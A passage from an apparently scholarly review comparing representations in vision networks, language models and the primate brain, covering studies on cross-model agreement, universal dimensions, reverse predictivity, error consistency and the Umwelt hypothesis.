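Two networks can more easily agree on which pictures are similar when the set is small. If it contains only two cars, both networks will probably pair them, whatever features they use. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on larger sets. With 1,024 pictures, the agreement score between a vision network and a language model was 0.135 for the 10 nearest neighbours. With 15 million, it was 0.008. In the larger set, the vision network matched a car to one in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about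 the same make of car.

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding pictures does not automatically lower the score. Agreement between vision and language models also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of a fixed 10 items. Vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

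Shi and colleagues interpret the fall more cautiously, because the 10 nearest of 15 million pictures are far closer to each other than the 10 nearest of 1,024. On their own photographs, the neighbour score also fell for pairs of vision networks as the collection grew, though more slowly than for vision-language pairs. Both teams' results are compatible with networks agreeing at a coarse scale and disagreeing at a fine one. The teams differ mainly on whether to call the coarse agreement convergence.

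Koepke and colleagues also added newer language models, for a total of 55. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not continue the original trend, and their agreement with vision networks levelled off.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) suggests that poor captions hid the trend. The study compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a large self-supervised vision transformer. The correlation between a language model's score on a broad knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 depended on the captions:

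| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short computer-written captions (CC3M) | 0.26, not significant |
| Short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Detailed captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The last row shows that a short caption works nearly as well as a long one if it describes what is in the picture, so length is not what matters most. On the detailed captions, agreement with DINOv3 did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics, so the trend seems to concern knowledge about the visible world rather than general capability.

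Better captions also raised the scores themselves. With detailed captions, scores between vision and language models exceeded 0.3 and were higher than CLIP's own match between pictures and text. Models trained on the same kind of data still agreed more, at about 0.5. The experiment addresses Koepke and colleagues' doubts about newer models, but it used sets of only 1,024 pictures, so it doesn't address their finding about fine detail.

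Agreement thus depends on the test material as well as on the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that this is expected, because a representation comes from both the network and the data it processes. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that statistical similarity cannot establish what a representation is about. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs for horses and also for cows seen in the dark. It could represent horses, with some mistakes, or a mixed category that includes both. Two networks with this pattern would match perfectly under either interpretation, so their match would not show that they had learned a category that exists in the world, or one that people use.

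### DINOv3 and the human brain

The studies of vision and language did not include the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) compared models with the brain directly, using eight versions of DINOv3 that they trained from scratch. Five versions ranged from 21 million to 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images, mostly ordinary pictures of the human environment. The other three shared one design and size, and each learned from 10 million images of a different kind: human-centred pictures, satellite photographs or microscope images of cells.

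They compared the networks with two of the datasets Gokce and colleagues used, one fMRI and one MEG. The scores are correlations from the usual regression.

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter network's average fMRI score from 0.03 to 0.09. The best voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan, reached 0.45 after training. These figures are low even allowing for noise. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 20 percent of the variation in the response, and 0.09 to less than 1 percent. The average is not comparable with the 0.69 that Gokce and colleagues report for the same fMRI recordings, because it covers a wide range of brain areas, including some outside the visual system, and Raugel and colleagues did not divide it by a noise ceiling. Training clearly makes the network more brain-like, but a score of 0.09 is weak support for the claim that the network and the brain share one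 representation.

The network and the brain matched better in their order of processing. Early layers of the network best predicted the first brain responses after a picture appeared, and later layers best predicted later ones. Raugel and colleagues report the correlation between layer depth and response time as 0.96 in their text and 0.84 in a figure caption. Across brain areas, the correlation between an area's best-matching layer and its distance from V1 was 0.38.

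#### Which areas the network matches first

Raugel and colleagues also measured when, during training, the score for each brain area reached half its final value. Averaged over the brain, this happened after about 2 percent of training, or some 800 million images. Scores for early visual areas such as V1 and V2 reached the halfway point soonest, and those for areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, took longest. The correlation between this time and an area's distance from V1 was 0.91.

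The areas that the network matched late in training also grow most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and contain less myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals (a correlation of −0.85). Raugel and colleagues suggest that training a network may reproduce part of the order in which the cortex matures, but their recordings came only from adults. A simpler explanation is that both systems need basic features such as edges before they can build more complex ones, which would produce a similar order even if the complex features differed.

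#### Size and type of image

Larger networks had higher scores at the end of training. The differences were statistically reliable but very small:

| Network | Parameters | Average fMRI score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in size added 0.011 to the score, and each step added less than the one before. The gains were larger in high-level areas than in V1 and V2. This comparison leaves out the 7-billion-parameter network, whose score of 0.09 comes from a separate analysis and is slightly lower than that of the smallest network here. The two analyses may differ in ways that affect the score, so the lower score doesn't establish a decline. But the evidence that size helps extends only to 1.1 billion parameters.

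The type of training image affected how brain-like the network became in every brain area Raugel and colleagues examined. All three training sets, including the pictures of cells, made the network more brain-like, which suggests that some visual features are useful almost everywhere. The network trained on human-centred pictures scored highest, even in V1. The researchers could not tell whether it benefited from familiar objects or just from familiar colours and textures.

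This result limits what we can conclude from the Platonic hypothesis. Three networks with the same design, size and training method differed in how closely they resembled the brain because they were trained on different kinds of images. They might converge if each had enough varied data, but the experiment does not show that a network would develop a humanlike representation without images like those people see.

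Within these limits, the study supports the view that larger and better-trained networks become more brain-like. It doesn't directly contradict the reported decline, because Raugel and colleagues did not relate brain scores to ImageNet accuracy, and they averaged their scores over much more of the brain than the human counterpart of IT.

### Do better networks make more humanlike errors?

Behaviour offers a different test of convergence on people. If a network sees as people do, it should fail on the same pictures. Error consistency, the name vision researchers give to Cohen's kappa in this setting, measures whether it does:

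error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person names 80 percent of the pictures correctly and a network 90 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 72 percent and both wrong on 2 percent, so the expected agreement is 74 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

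*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Altered pictures are more useful for this comparison than ordinary photographs, on which both people and networks make few errors.

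The best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. More accurate networks made more humanlike errors on only five of them: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these five, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Networks trained on very large collections did best, especially CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images.

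The limit on kappa that Qian and colleagues derived probably explains part of this split. On the five sets, people were more accurate than the networks, so a better network came closer to human accuracy and could reach a higher kappa. On the other 12, the networks were already more accurate than people, so further gains moved them away from human accuracy. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because a network called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was very accurate on the altered pictures but scored poorly on error consistency.

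Later studies have found improvement, but not a close match with people. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models trained on web-scale datasets using images distorted in new ways, and found error consistency with people between 0.15 and 0.45.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the human data from 2021 after grouping the alterations by how difficult people had found them. Models trained on images and text made the most consistently humanlike errors. On moderately difficult pictures, people still agreed more with each other than with any model about which pictures were hard. The models did better when compared only on pictures that both the model and the person got wrong. Several matched people's wrong answers nearly as closely as people matched each other's.

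Models trained on large datasets therefore provide some of the best evidence against the idea that vision models generally become less humanlike as they become more accurate. But like the DINOv3 results, these findings concern broad training and accuracy on difficult pictures, not ImageNet accuracy alone.

### Agreement among networks without agreement with people

The same experiments show that networks can converge with each other while remaining different from people. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced error consistency to this field, found that convolutional networks of different designs made very similar errors, but their agreement with people was barely above chance. Even the brain-inspired CORnet-S behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

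Geirhos and colleagues extended the finding a year later. On sketches, most networks made very similar errors, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers, and whether they had trained with labels, without labels or with adversarial images. People's errors followed a different pattern. A few networks trained on large datasets, including CLIP, were the first whose errors matched people's more closely than those of standard networks.

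The arguments of Huh and colleagues can explain why networks resemble each other without assuming any similarity to people. If training narrows the possible solutions, networks trained on the same task and data should find similar ones. But those solutions may include shortcuts that happen to work on the shared data, such as recognising an object by its usual background.

Geirhos and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested two of its predictions: that two copies of one network would make different errors if trained on very different pictures, and that two very different networks would make similar errors if trained on the same pictures. Their results supported both. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural data, where adversarially trained networks resembled one another far more than they resembled monkeys.

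Agreement among networks is therefore poor evidence that they have found the one correct way to represent the world, unless their training data also differ. The match between vision and language models is stronger evidence than the match between two ImageNet networks for this reason. Even that match may partly reflect human choices, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could make models humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

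Convergence may also be partial. Universal dimensions are the directions in a representation that many differently built models learn. Networks could share some of these dimensions with the brain and still differ from it in the rest of their activity.

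## The case that models and brains share a core and differ outside it

A network could share some features with the brain and have many others that the brain lacks. If the shared features stayed much the same while the others changed as networks became more accurate, neural predictivity would level off, as it does in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments. Measures that depend on the whole network could then fall. Several research groups have therefore tried to separate the parts of a network that match the brain from the parts that don't.

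### Scoring each dimension of a network

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, divided each network's activity into principal components. The first component is the weighted sum of units that varies most from picture to picture. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component is one dimension of the representation, and each dimension received two scores:

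1. **Universality.** A regression predicts the dimension from the activity of another network, and the result is the correlation between predicted and actual values on pictures left out of the fitting. Chen and Bonner repeated this with every other network in the set and took the median.
2. **Brain similarity.** The same kind of regression predicts the dimension from the fMRI responses of a person's visual cortex. The score is the average over eight people.

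Universality ranges from near 0 for a dimension that only one network learns to near 1 for a dimension that every network learns. The pictures were 872 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen.

Chen and Bonner used three sets of trained networks, and the networks within each set differed in one respect. The last two columns give the correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for a component's rank (first, second, third and so on).

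| What varied | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, while a small group scored high on both. Hardly any dimension matched the brain well without also being universal. If a particular design or training task made a network resemble the brain, there should have been many such dimensions.

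Rank matters because the first components carry the most variation, which makes them easier to detect in other networks and in brain scans. Controlling for rank removed roughly half of the correlation, but the rest remained in every set.

Untrained networks also had universal dimensions, because random filters produce some of the same patterns when they process the same photographs. But these dimensions matched the brain much less closely than trained networks' universal dimensions did, so training must contribute something that the photographs alone do not.

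Chen and Bonner then kept only the 10 or 5 most universal dimensions of each network and repeated an ordinary representational similarity analysis. The match with visual cortex rose slightly in all three sets of trained networks.

A handful of dimensions can therefore match the score of a whole network. Networks and brains may still share more than ten dimensions. Distances between pictures depend mostly on the dimensions that vary most, and the universal ones tend to be among these. Each fMRI measurement also pools the activity of many neurons, so it might not register a finer feature that the network shares with single neurons in IT. Chen and Bonner found the same pattern after adjusting for how reliably the scans agreed across people, but that adjustment corrects only for noise and cannot recover detail that the scanner doesn't resolve.

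Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension for red pixels, but that dimension would have little to do with the brain.

### What the shared dimensions contain

To see what universal dimensions represent, Chen and Bonner examined the 100 most universal ones from the penultimate layers of the networks trained on different tasks. These dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. Distances between photographs along these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with distances based on the meaning of their captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was zero.

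Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined this more thoroughly in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which covered 162 models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which combine information from different image patches without convolution or attention) and 3 hybrids. Some were trained on ImageNet, others on larger collections, images with text, or specialised tasks such as estimating depth. The test pictures were 22,248 photographs from THINGS, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

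For each model, the team computed the similarity of every pair of pictures in the penultimate layer. They then looked for 50 dimensions that reproduce this table of similarities:

S ≈ W Wᵀ

S is the table, and W gives every picture a value on every dimension. The values cannot be negative, so a dimension can only add to the similarity of two pictures. This tends to produce dimensions that people can interpret, such as one that is high for animals and near zero for everything else.

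To compare two models, the team paired each dimension of one with one dimension of the other, choosing the pairs for the best overall match. They measured the agreement within a pair as the squared cosine between the two lists of values. Suppose a dimension in model A has the values 3 for a dog, 4 for a ginger cat and 0 for a fire engine, and a dimension in model B has 4, 3 and 0. Both lists have length 5, so the cosine is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, and its square is 0.92. If model B's dimension instead responds to reddish things, with the values 0, 3 and 4, the cosine is 12 / 25 = 0.48, and its square is 0.23. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

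The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The highest attainable score was about 0.84, the level at which independent runs of the analysis on the same model agreed, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64 percent of it.

For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, people then looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values and judged what the pictures had in common. They found no interpretable pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 percent represented a kind of object or concept, alone or together with a visual property. Raters agreed with the majority label about two thirds of the time, so individual labels are uncertain, but the difference between 78 and 4 percent is far too large for loose labelling to explain.

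A second analysis did not depend on raters. If a dimension represents kinds of object, its values should vary more between kinds than among the 12 pictures of one kind. Differences between kinds accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions, but about 29 percent in the least universal tenth. The remaining variation, among pictures of the same kind, can come from colour, texture or viewpoint.

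#### Predicting IT and human choices

Models whose dimensions were more universal on average better predicted IT responses in two macaques (correlation of 0.74) and agreed more with people's odd-one-out choices (correlation of 0.76).

The weaker models in the sample may partly explain these correlations. The sample included 25 networks from the Taskonomy project, each trained on one narrow visual task, and these had low universality. Mahner and colleagues made a better comparison by splitting each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted IT better and agreed with people on 42 percent of triplets, compared with 37 percent for the other half.

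If Muttenthaler and colleagues' limit of 67.2 percent applies here, the universal half gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to that limit. The full network may do better, because reducing it to 25 dimensions discards information. Still, the shared dimensions alone fall far short of reproducing human judgments.

Universality rose in eight of nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments, as did the match to IT and to behaviour. This suggests that models that become more humanlike also tend to become more like other models.

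#### Concepts in the core, visual detail in the rest

These results seem to conflict with an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025). It used a similar method on a small set of networks and found that visual properties dominated the networks' dimensions, whereas semantic properties, such as being an animal or a tool, dominate the dimensions behind people's judgments.

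The two findings are compatible because the 2025 study measured which properties carry the most weight in a network, while the 2026 study identified which properties recur across networks. Mahner and colleagues also measured how much worse the similarity table became when they removed a dimension. The loss had almost no relation to universality (a correlation of 0.01), so model-specific dimensions shape a network's similarities as much as universal ones do. A network can therefore have a dimension for fruit, as other networks and people do, and still place a strawberry closer to a fire engine than to a banana because other dimensions outweigh it.

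The shared dimensions are a core in the sense that many systems have them, but they may not be central to how any particular network works. In Chen and Bonner's analysis, universal dimensions tended to have the most variation, and a few were enough to match the brain scans. But in the penultimate layers that Mahner and colleagues studied, universal dimensions were no more important to the network than the others.

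The shared core may also be partly texture-like. Before comparing networks, Chen and Bonner kept only each filter's strongest response to a picture, which records that a feature is present but not where. A face and a jumble of its parts could then produce similar responses. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, cite studies in which ordinary networks relied on texture while people relied more on overall shape. Two systems could share features, and even use them to group pictures by kind, without representing the features' arrangement in the same way.

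### Predicting the network from the brain

Chen and Bonner's brain similarity score measures how well brain responses predict the network's, the reverse of the usual test. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, did the same with recordings from IT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study in March 2026.

York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the pictures as 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten objects, including a bear, a face, a chair and a plane. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference report on this research, reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The monkeys performed 45 tasks, one for each pair of objects they had to tell apart.

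Muzellec and Kar call the usual test, which predicts neurons from network units, forward predictivity. Reverse predictivity exchanges the two sides:

x = Yv + ε

x is one unit's activity across the pictures, Y is the responses of all the recorded neurons, v is the fitted weights, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The network's score is the share of variance explained, averaged over its units.

Units with no counterpart in the brain lower this score, whereas the forward regression can ignore them.

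Muzellec and Kar found that networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that IT could not predict. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found an example in a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR. Using the older recordings from 168 sites, they found that IT explained only 12 percent of the variance in one late layer's units.

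*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* gives a related warning about the forward test. A regression can predict brain responses well from units that individually resemble nothing in the brain. In this study, network units that responded mainly to one category, such as faces, lacked the stable response profiles of the human brain regions that do the same, and they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those regions' responses.

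#### Is the asymmetry real?

A few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of IT. A network unit may be unpredictable because the recordings missed the neurons that match it, which would make any network look less like the brain than it is.

Muzellec and Kar respond by comparing monkeys with each other. They could predict one monkey's neurons from the other's equally well in both directions. They conclude that the asymmetry between networks and monkeys reflects a real mismatch. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also compares models and brains in both directions, using the kind of mapping that works between animals as its standard.

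The control rules out the possibility that regression always favours one direction, but it is less decisive about the effects of sampling. Two monkeys with electrodes in the same area should predict each other about equally well because they are the same kind of system and the experimenters sampled them in the same way. A network is a different kind of system, and the experimenter can read out every one of its units. The safer conclusion is that the recorded neurons do not carry much of what the network represents, though other neurons in IT might. Muzellec and Kar's phrase for the unmatched part, "biologically inaccessible dimensions", implies the stronger claim that no neurons in IT carry it.

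Chen and Bonner also found that brain responses could not predict most of a network's dimensions. They used fMRI, which covers the whole of visual cortex, though coarsely. Electrodes may miss neurons and fMRI may miss detail, but it would be a coincidence if two such different weaknesses led to the same wrong result.

#### Matched units and behaviour

The units that IT predicts well also explain behaviour better. Muzellec and Kar compared the best-predicted tenth of a network's units with the worst-predicted tenth, and found that the best-predicted units better explained which pictures macaques and 80 people found easy or hard. The difference appeared in AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet50v2 and a vision transformer, and the link with behaviour held across object categories.

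Similarly, they found that the monkey IT neurons best predicted by another monkey's IT were also better at predicting human behaviour. So some of a brain's neurons, like some of a model's units, match other brains more closely and matter more for recognition than the rest. Some of the poorly predicted neurons may just be noisy, but noise can't explain the poorly predicted network units, which give the same response every time they process the same picture.

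York University quotes Kar as saying that the models are not good hypotheses about the brain if the reverse prediction fails. That seems too strict a judgment of a whole network. If the matched units can be identified, a neuroscientist could use them as the model and set the rest aside. Kar's group proposes something similar in its autism research.

### Does the unmatched part grow with accuracy?

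The evidence on whether more accurate networks have a larger unmatched part is indirect and does not all point the same way.

The closest support comes from the abstract of a talk by Muzellec, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*. It reports that larger capacity and training for performance on a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity. Both changes usually raise ImageNet accuracy, so one would expect a larger asymmetry in more accurate networks, but neither is the same as accuracy. A large network also has more units to predict from the neurons, and Muzellec and Kar list the number of feature dimensions among the influences on the reverse predictivity score.

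The talk's abstract also describes networks trained for several behaviourally meaningful goals at once, which improved in both directions. If that result holds up, networks can perform well without losing reverse predictivity. In York University's announcement, Kar warns that the difference between models and brains will widen unless researchers correct it. He bases this forecast on how networks are currently built, and the announcement includes no measured trend in accuracy to support it.

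Mahner and colleagues directly tested whether accuracy was related to universality. The correlation between accuracy and average universality was −0.04 among the 101 models with an ImageNet score, and the correlation between number of parameters and average universality was 0.08 across all 162 models. Since universality was associated with the match to IT and to human choices, a strong general drift away from human vision should have shown up as a negative correlation.

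This result doesn't settle the matter either, because every model gets exactly 50 dimensions, whatever its size. The analysis measures how typical those dimensions are and would miss a growing number of smaller, unshared dimensions beyond the fiftieth. The main results were much the same with other numbers of dimensions, up to 200, but a large network has thousands of units. A correlation over the whole range of accuracy could also hide a rise followed by a fall, which Linsley and colleagues report for IT.

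#### Making networks easier to predict

Kostousov and colleagues showed that training can change the asymmetry. In any network, the variation carried by each principal component shrinks from the first to the later ones, roughly as

λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

where λ_i is the share of variation in component i. With a larger exponent α, the first few components carry more of the total. The team added a penalty during training that pushed α towards a chosen value and left everything else the same.

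The larger α became, the better IT predicted the network. Reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 percent. A combined score, which falls when the two directions differ, rose from about 20 to 31 percent:

combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

The network seems to have lost a good part of its ability to predict neurons, although Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward predictivity (F) as modest. Going by their rounded figures, F fell from around 60, when reverse predictivity (R) was 12 and the combined score was 20, to about 33, when R was 29 and the combined score was 31. The formula need not hold exactly for medians over several training runs, and rounding makes the first value of F very uncertain.

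The networks also became simpler, with their variation concentrated in fewer dimensions. A simple network is easier to predict from a limited set of neurons, whether or not it is more like a brain. The gains in reverse predictivity continued past an α of about 1, the value earlier researchers had measured in visual cortex. Reverse predictivity is therefore informative only alongside forward predictivity. A network that responded only to overall brightness might score well on reverse predictivity but explain almost nothing about IT.

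### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Researchers disagree about why a shared core would exist. On the Platonic view, capable systems share representations because they are all approaching the same model of reality. Bosch and colleagues propose instead that systems share only what their circumstances have in common.

*Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it doesn't see red. According to the hypothesis, an animal's surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and energy supply together determine what it represents. For a network, the corresponding constraints are its design, training data and training objective.

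The two views lead to different expectations:

| | Platonic view | Umwelt view |
|---|---|---|
| What capable systems share | One model of the world | Whatever their constraints have in common |
| What a difference between systems means | Incomplete convergence, or noise | Often an adaptation to different needs |
| Effect of more data and capacity | Differences shrink | Systematic differences remain |
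| Systems with very different data and goals | Converge if they are capable enough | Form separate clusters |

The left column follows Bosch and colleagues' reading. Huh and colleagues themselves allow that a network trained for one narrow task may not converge.

#### Evidence from animals and people

Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between visual systems are too orderly to be noise. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that serve as a compass to navigate by the stars. Individual people also differ from one another. Those who learn to read develop a brain region for written words, and people represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones.

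These cases show that biology doesn't produce one representation for all purposes. They are weaker evidence against the Platonic view as Huh and colleagues state it, because Huh and colleagues assume systems with access to much the same information and the capacity to use it. A bee lacks a person's senses and brain. Bosch and colleagues reply in a footnote that a bee with more brain capacity and data would still not have human representations, which is plausible but hard to test.

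#### Evidence from networks

They attribute the resemblance of current networks to each other and to the brain to human influence. People took the photographs, named the categories and chose the tasks, and engineers borrowed ideas such as layered processing from the visual system, so all these networks have a human-centred Umwelt. If so, the studies of convergence have sampled a single cluster and could not have found the others.

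Some results fit this explanation. In Mahner and colleagues' study, the Taskonomy networks had an average universality between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the type of task, while the median for all models was 0.22. Networks that classified objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that worked on edges or depth. A separate comparison covered four networks that differed only in training data. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

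Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor in a model's design or training accounts for universality. That is true of the whole sample, but the type of task explained about 60 percent of the variation among the Taskonomy networks. Several of their other comparisons involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out sizeable effects. The data are therefore more compatible with the Umwelt view than their summary suggests.

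Chen and Bonner have a preliminary result that counts against Bosch and colleagues' view. They compared networks with the same design and objective, trained on images of objects, complex scenes, faces or places. The networks still shared a subset of dimensions, and these again matched the brain best. But all four image collections are photographs of a human environment, so Bosch and colleagues could reply that the constraints still overlapped.

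The 20 networks in Chen and Bonner's first set had the same design, task and training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. Most of their dimensions were still unique to one network. If unshared dimensions were adaptations, networks with identical constraints should have few of them. Much of what networks don't share must therefore be an accident of training or a leftover from the random start, which is closer to the Platonic account. Bosch and colleagues count differences due to random starting weights as systematic, but it is difficult to see what need such differences could serve.

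Other mismatches are clearly systematic. For example, Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks share errors with one another that they don't share with people. Noise would not make many networks depart from human vision in the same way. Both noise and systematic differences exist, and a score such as reverse predictivity does not separate them.

The Umwelt view has its own weakness. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal and explain them as overlap between constraints. Without an independent way to measure that overlap, the hypothesis can explain any amount of agreement after the fact. To address this, they propose training networks under much more varied conditions, such as non-visual senses, other animals' environments, limits on energy and wiring, or a body to control, and mapping which conditions produce similar representations.

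They also predict that if a very large model combined the Umwelten of many different systems, only some of its subspaces would resemble any one of them, and the model as a whole would be a poor model of human vision. Forward predictivity could then stay high while reverse predictivity fell, because the model would still contain the humanlike subspaces along with a growing number of others.

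## How far the trend depends on the measure and on the models compared

Much of the dispute over accuracy and similarity to the brain rests on one experiment, in which Najib Majaj, Ha Hong and colleagues recorded from V4 and IT in two macaques. Analyses using these recordings have variously found that similarity falls among the most accurate networks, that it levels off, and that its correlation with accuracy is −0.70 or 0.83. Because the analyses share so much of their data, most of the disagreement probably comes from how the teams chose and compared their networks.

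### Four results from overlapping recordings

The monkeys saw 5,760 grey pictures of rendered objects. Qian and colleagues and Gokce and colleagues each used 3,200 of them, while Gokce and Schrimpf used 2,560. These add up to 5,760, so the teams may have used different parts of the set. That would hardly explain the disagreement, because Gokce and Schrimpf's scores were almost the same on the recordings Brain-Score keeps private. Their plateau also appeared in an average score that includes V1 and V2, for which the neurons came from another experiment. But Gokce and colleagues later found a plateau in the V4 and IT recordings alone.

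Linsley and colleagues (2025) found the rise and fall in Brain-Score's version of the recordings. The earlier study by Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used three Brain-Score datasets, which included natural images and pictures of grey rendered objects. The rendered objects are consistent with the Majaj and Hong experiment.

| Study | Networks | Compared with | Layer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
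| Linsley and colleagues (2025) | Public | ImageNet accuracy, best scores only | Best-fitting | Regression, IT | Rise to about 70 percent, then fall |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600, trained for the study | Computing power | Fixed for each brain area | Regression, average of four areas | Rise, then plateau |
| Gokce and colleagues | The same collection | Accuracy, all networks | Fixed for each brain area | Regression, IT | Correlation of 0.83 |
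| Qian and colleagues | 43, public | ImageNet accuracy, all networks | Last before the label scores | Decision variable correlation, V4 and IT | Correlation of −0.70 |

The last two rows conflict most directly. Both teams related accuracy to likeness on 3,200 pictures and counted every network in the sample, yet their correlations have opposite signs. Differences in the networks, the layer and the measure are more likely reasons than differences in the brain areas or neurons. Pooling V4 with IT can't explain the conflict, because Gokce and colleagues also found a positive correlation in V4 alone (0.70). The two teams did not use exactly the same neurons, but Qian and colleagues also found a negative correlation in another monkey.

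### What makes one network more accurate than another

A correlation depends on the range it covers. Take eight imaginary networks:

| Accuracy (percent) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and likeness correlate at 0.87 across all eight networks, but at −0.98 across the last three. Gokce and colleagues' collection resembles the full set of eight, since it includes networks that learned from a single picture per category. Qian and colleagues' networks, with accuracies between 57 and 85 percent, are more like the last three. The example shows that a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with likeness falling once accuracy passes 60 percent, though it doesn't show that real scores fall this way.

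The collections also differ in why some networks are more accurate than others. Gokce and colleagues' collection contains 620 networks, covering 335 combinations of design and training set. Most of the designs were trained with one standard recipe, which varied the pictures only by cropping and mirroring them, although the vision transformers and ConvNeXts used their designers' own recipes. An inaccurate network in this collection is therefore usually small or was trained on few pictures.

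Qian and colleagues' 43 networks were all trained on ImageNet, so differences in their accuracy come from design, size and training recipe. The positive and negative correlations can both be true. The positive one mainly shows that a network becomes more brain-like as it learns to recognise objects at all, while the negative one concerns later changes engineers made to get more accuracy from the same training images.

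Plotting results against computing power makes the second effect hard to see. Gokce and colleagues (2026) calculate computing power as the number of training pictures times the operations to process one picture. Two networks can have the same computing power but differ in accuracy because one had a better recipe. If the more accurate network predicted IT less well, the fitted curve would pass between them.

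The 12 larger public networks that followed the fitted curves do not fill this gap, because nine of them learned from captions or by self-supervision. In Linsley and colleagues' 2025 test with the TIMM library, every network had its final training on ImageNet. So a plateau among broadly trained networks is compatible with a fall among networks tuned to ImageNet's labels.

### The best of many and the best of few

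Linsley and colleagues base their claim on the accuracy frontier, but the best score in a group of networks depends partly on the group's size.

Suppose that accuracy makes no difference at all. At every level, networks score 0.45 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the scores follow a bell curve. The expected best score is then:

| Networks in the group | Expected best score |
|---|---|
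| 5 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.496 |
| 50 | 0.517 |
| 100 | 0.525 |

If there are 50 networks of middling accuracy and only 5 at the top, the frontier falls by about 0.03 even though there is no trend. If there are also only a few networks of low accuracy, the frontier rises towards the crowded middle and then falls, which is the shape Linsley and colleagues report.

Uneven sampling could therefore explain some of the fall on Brain-Score in both 2023 and 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the TIMM networks, because 111 of them reached the human range of accuracy, though only four exceeded it.

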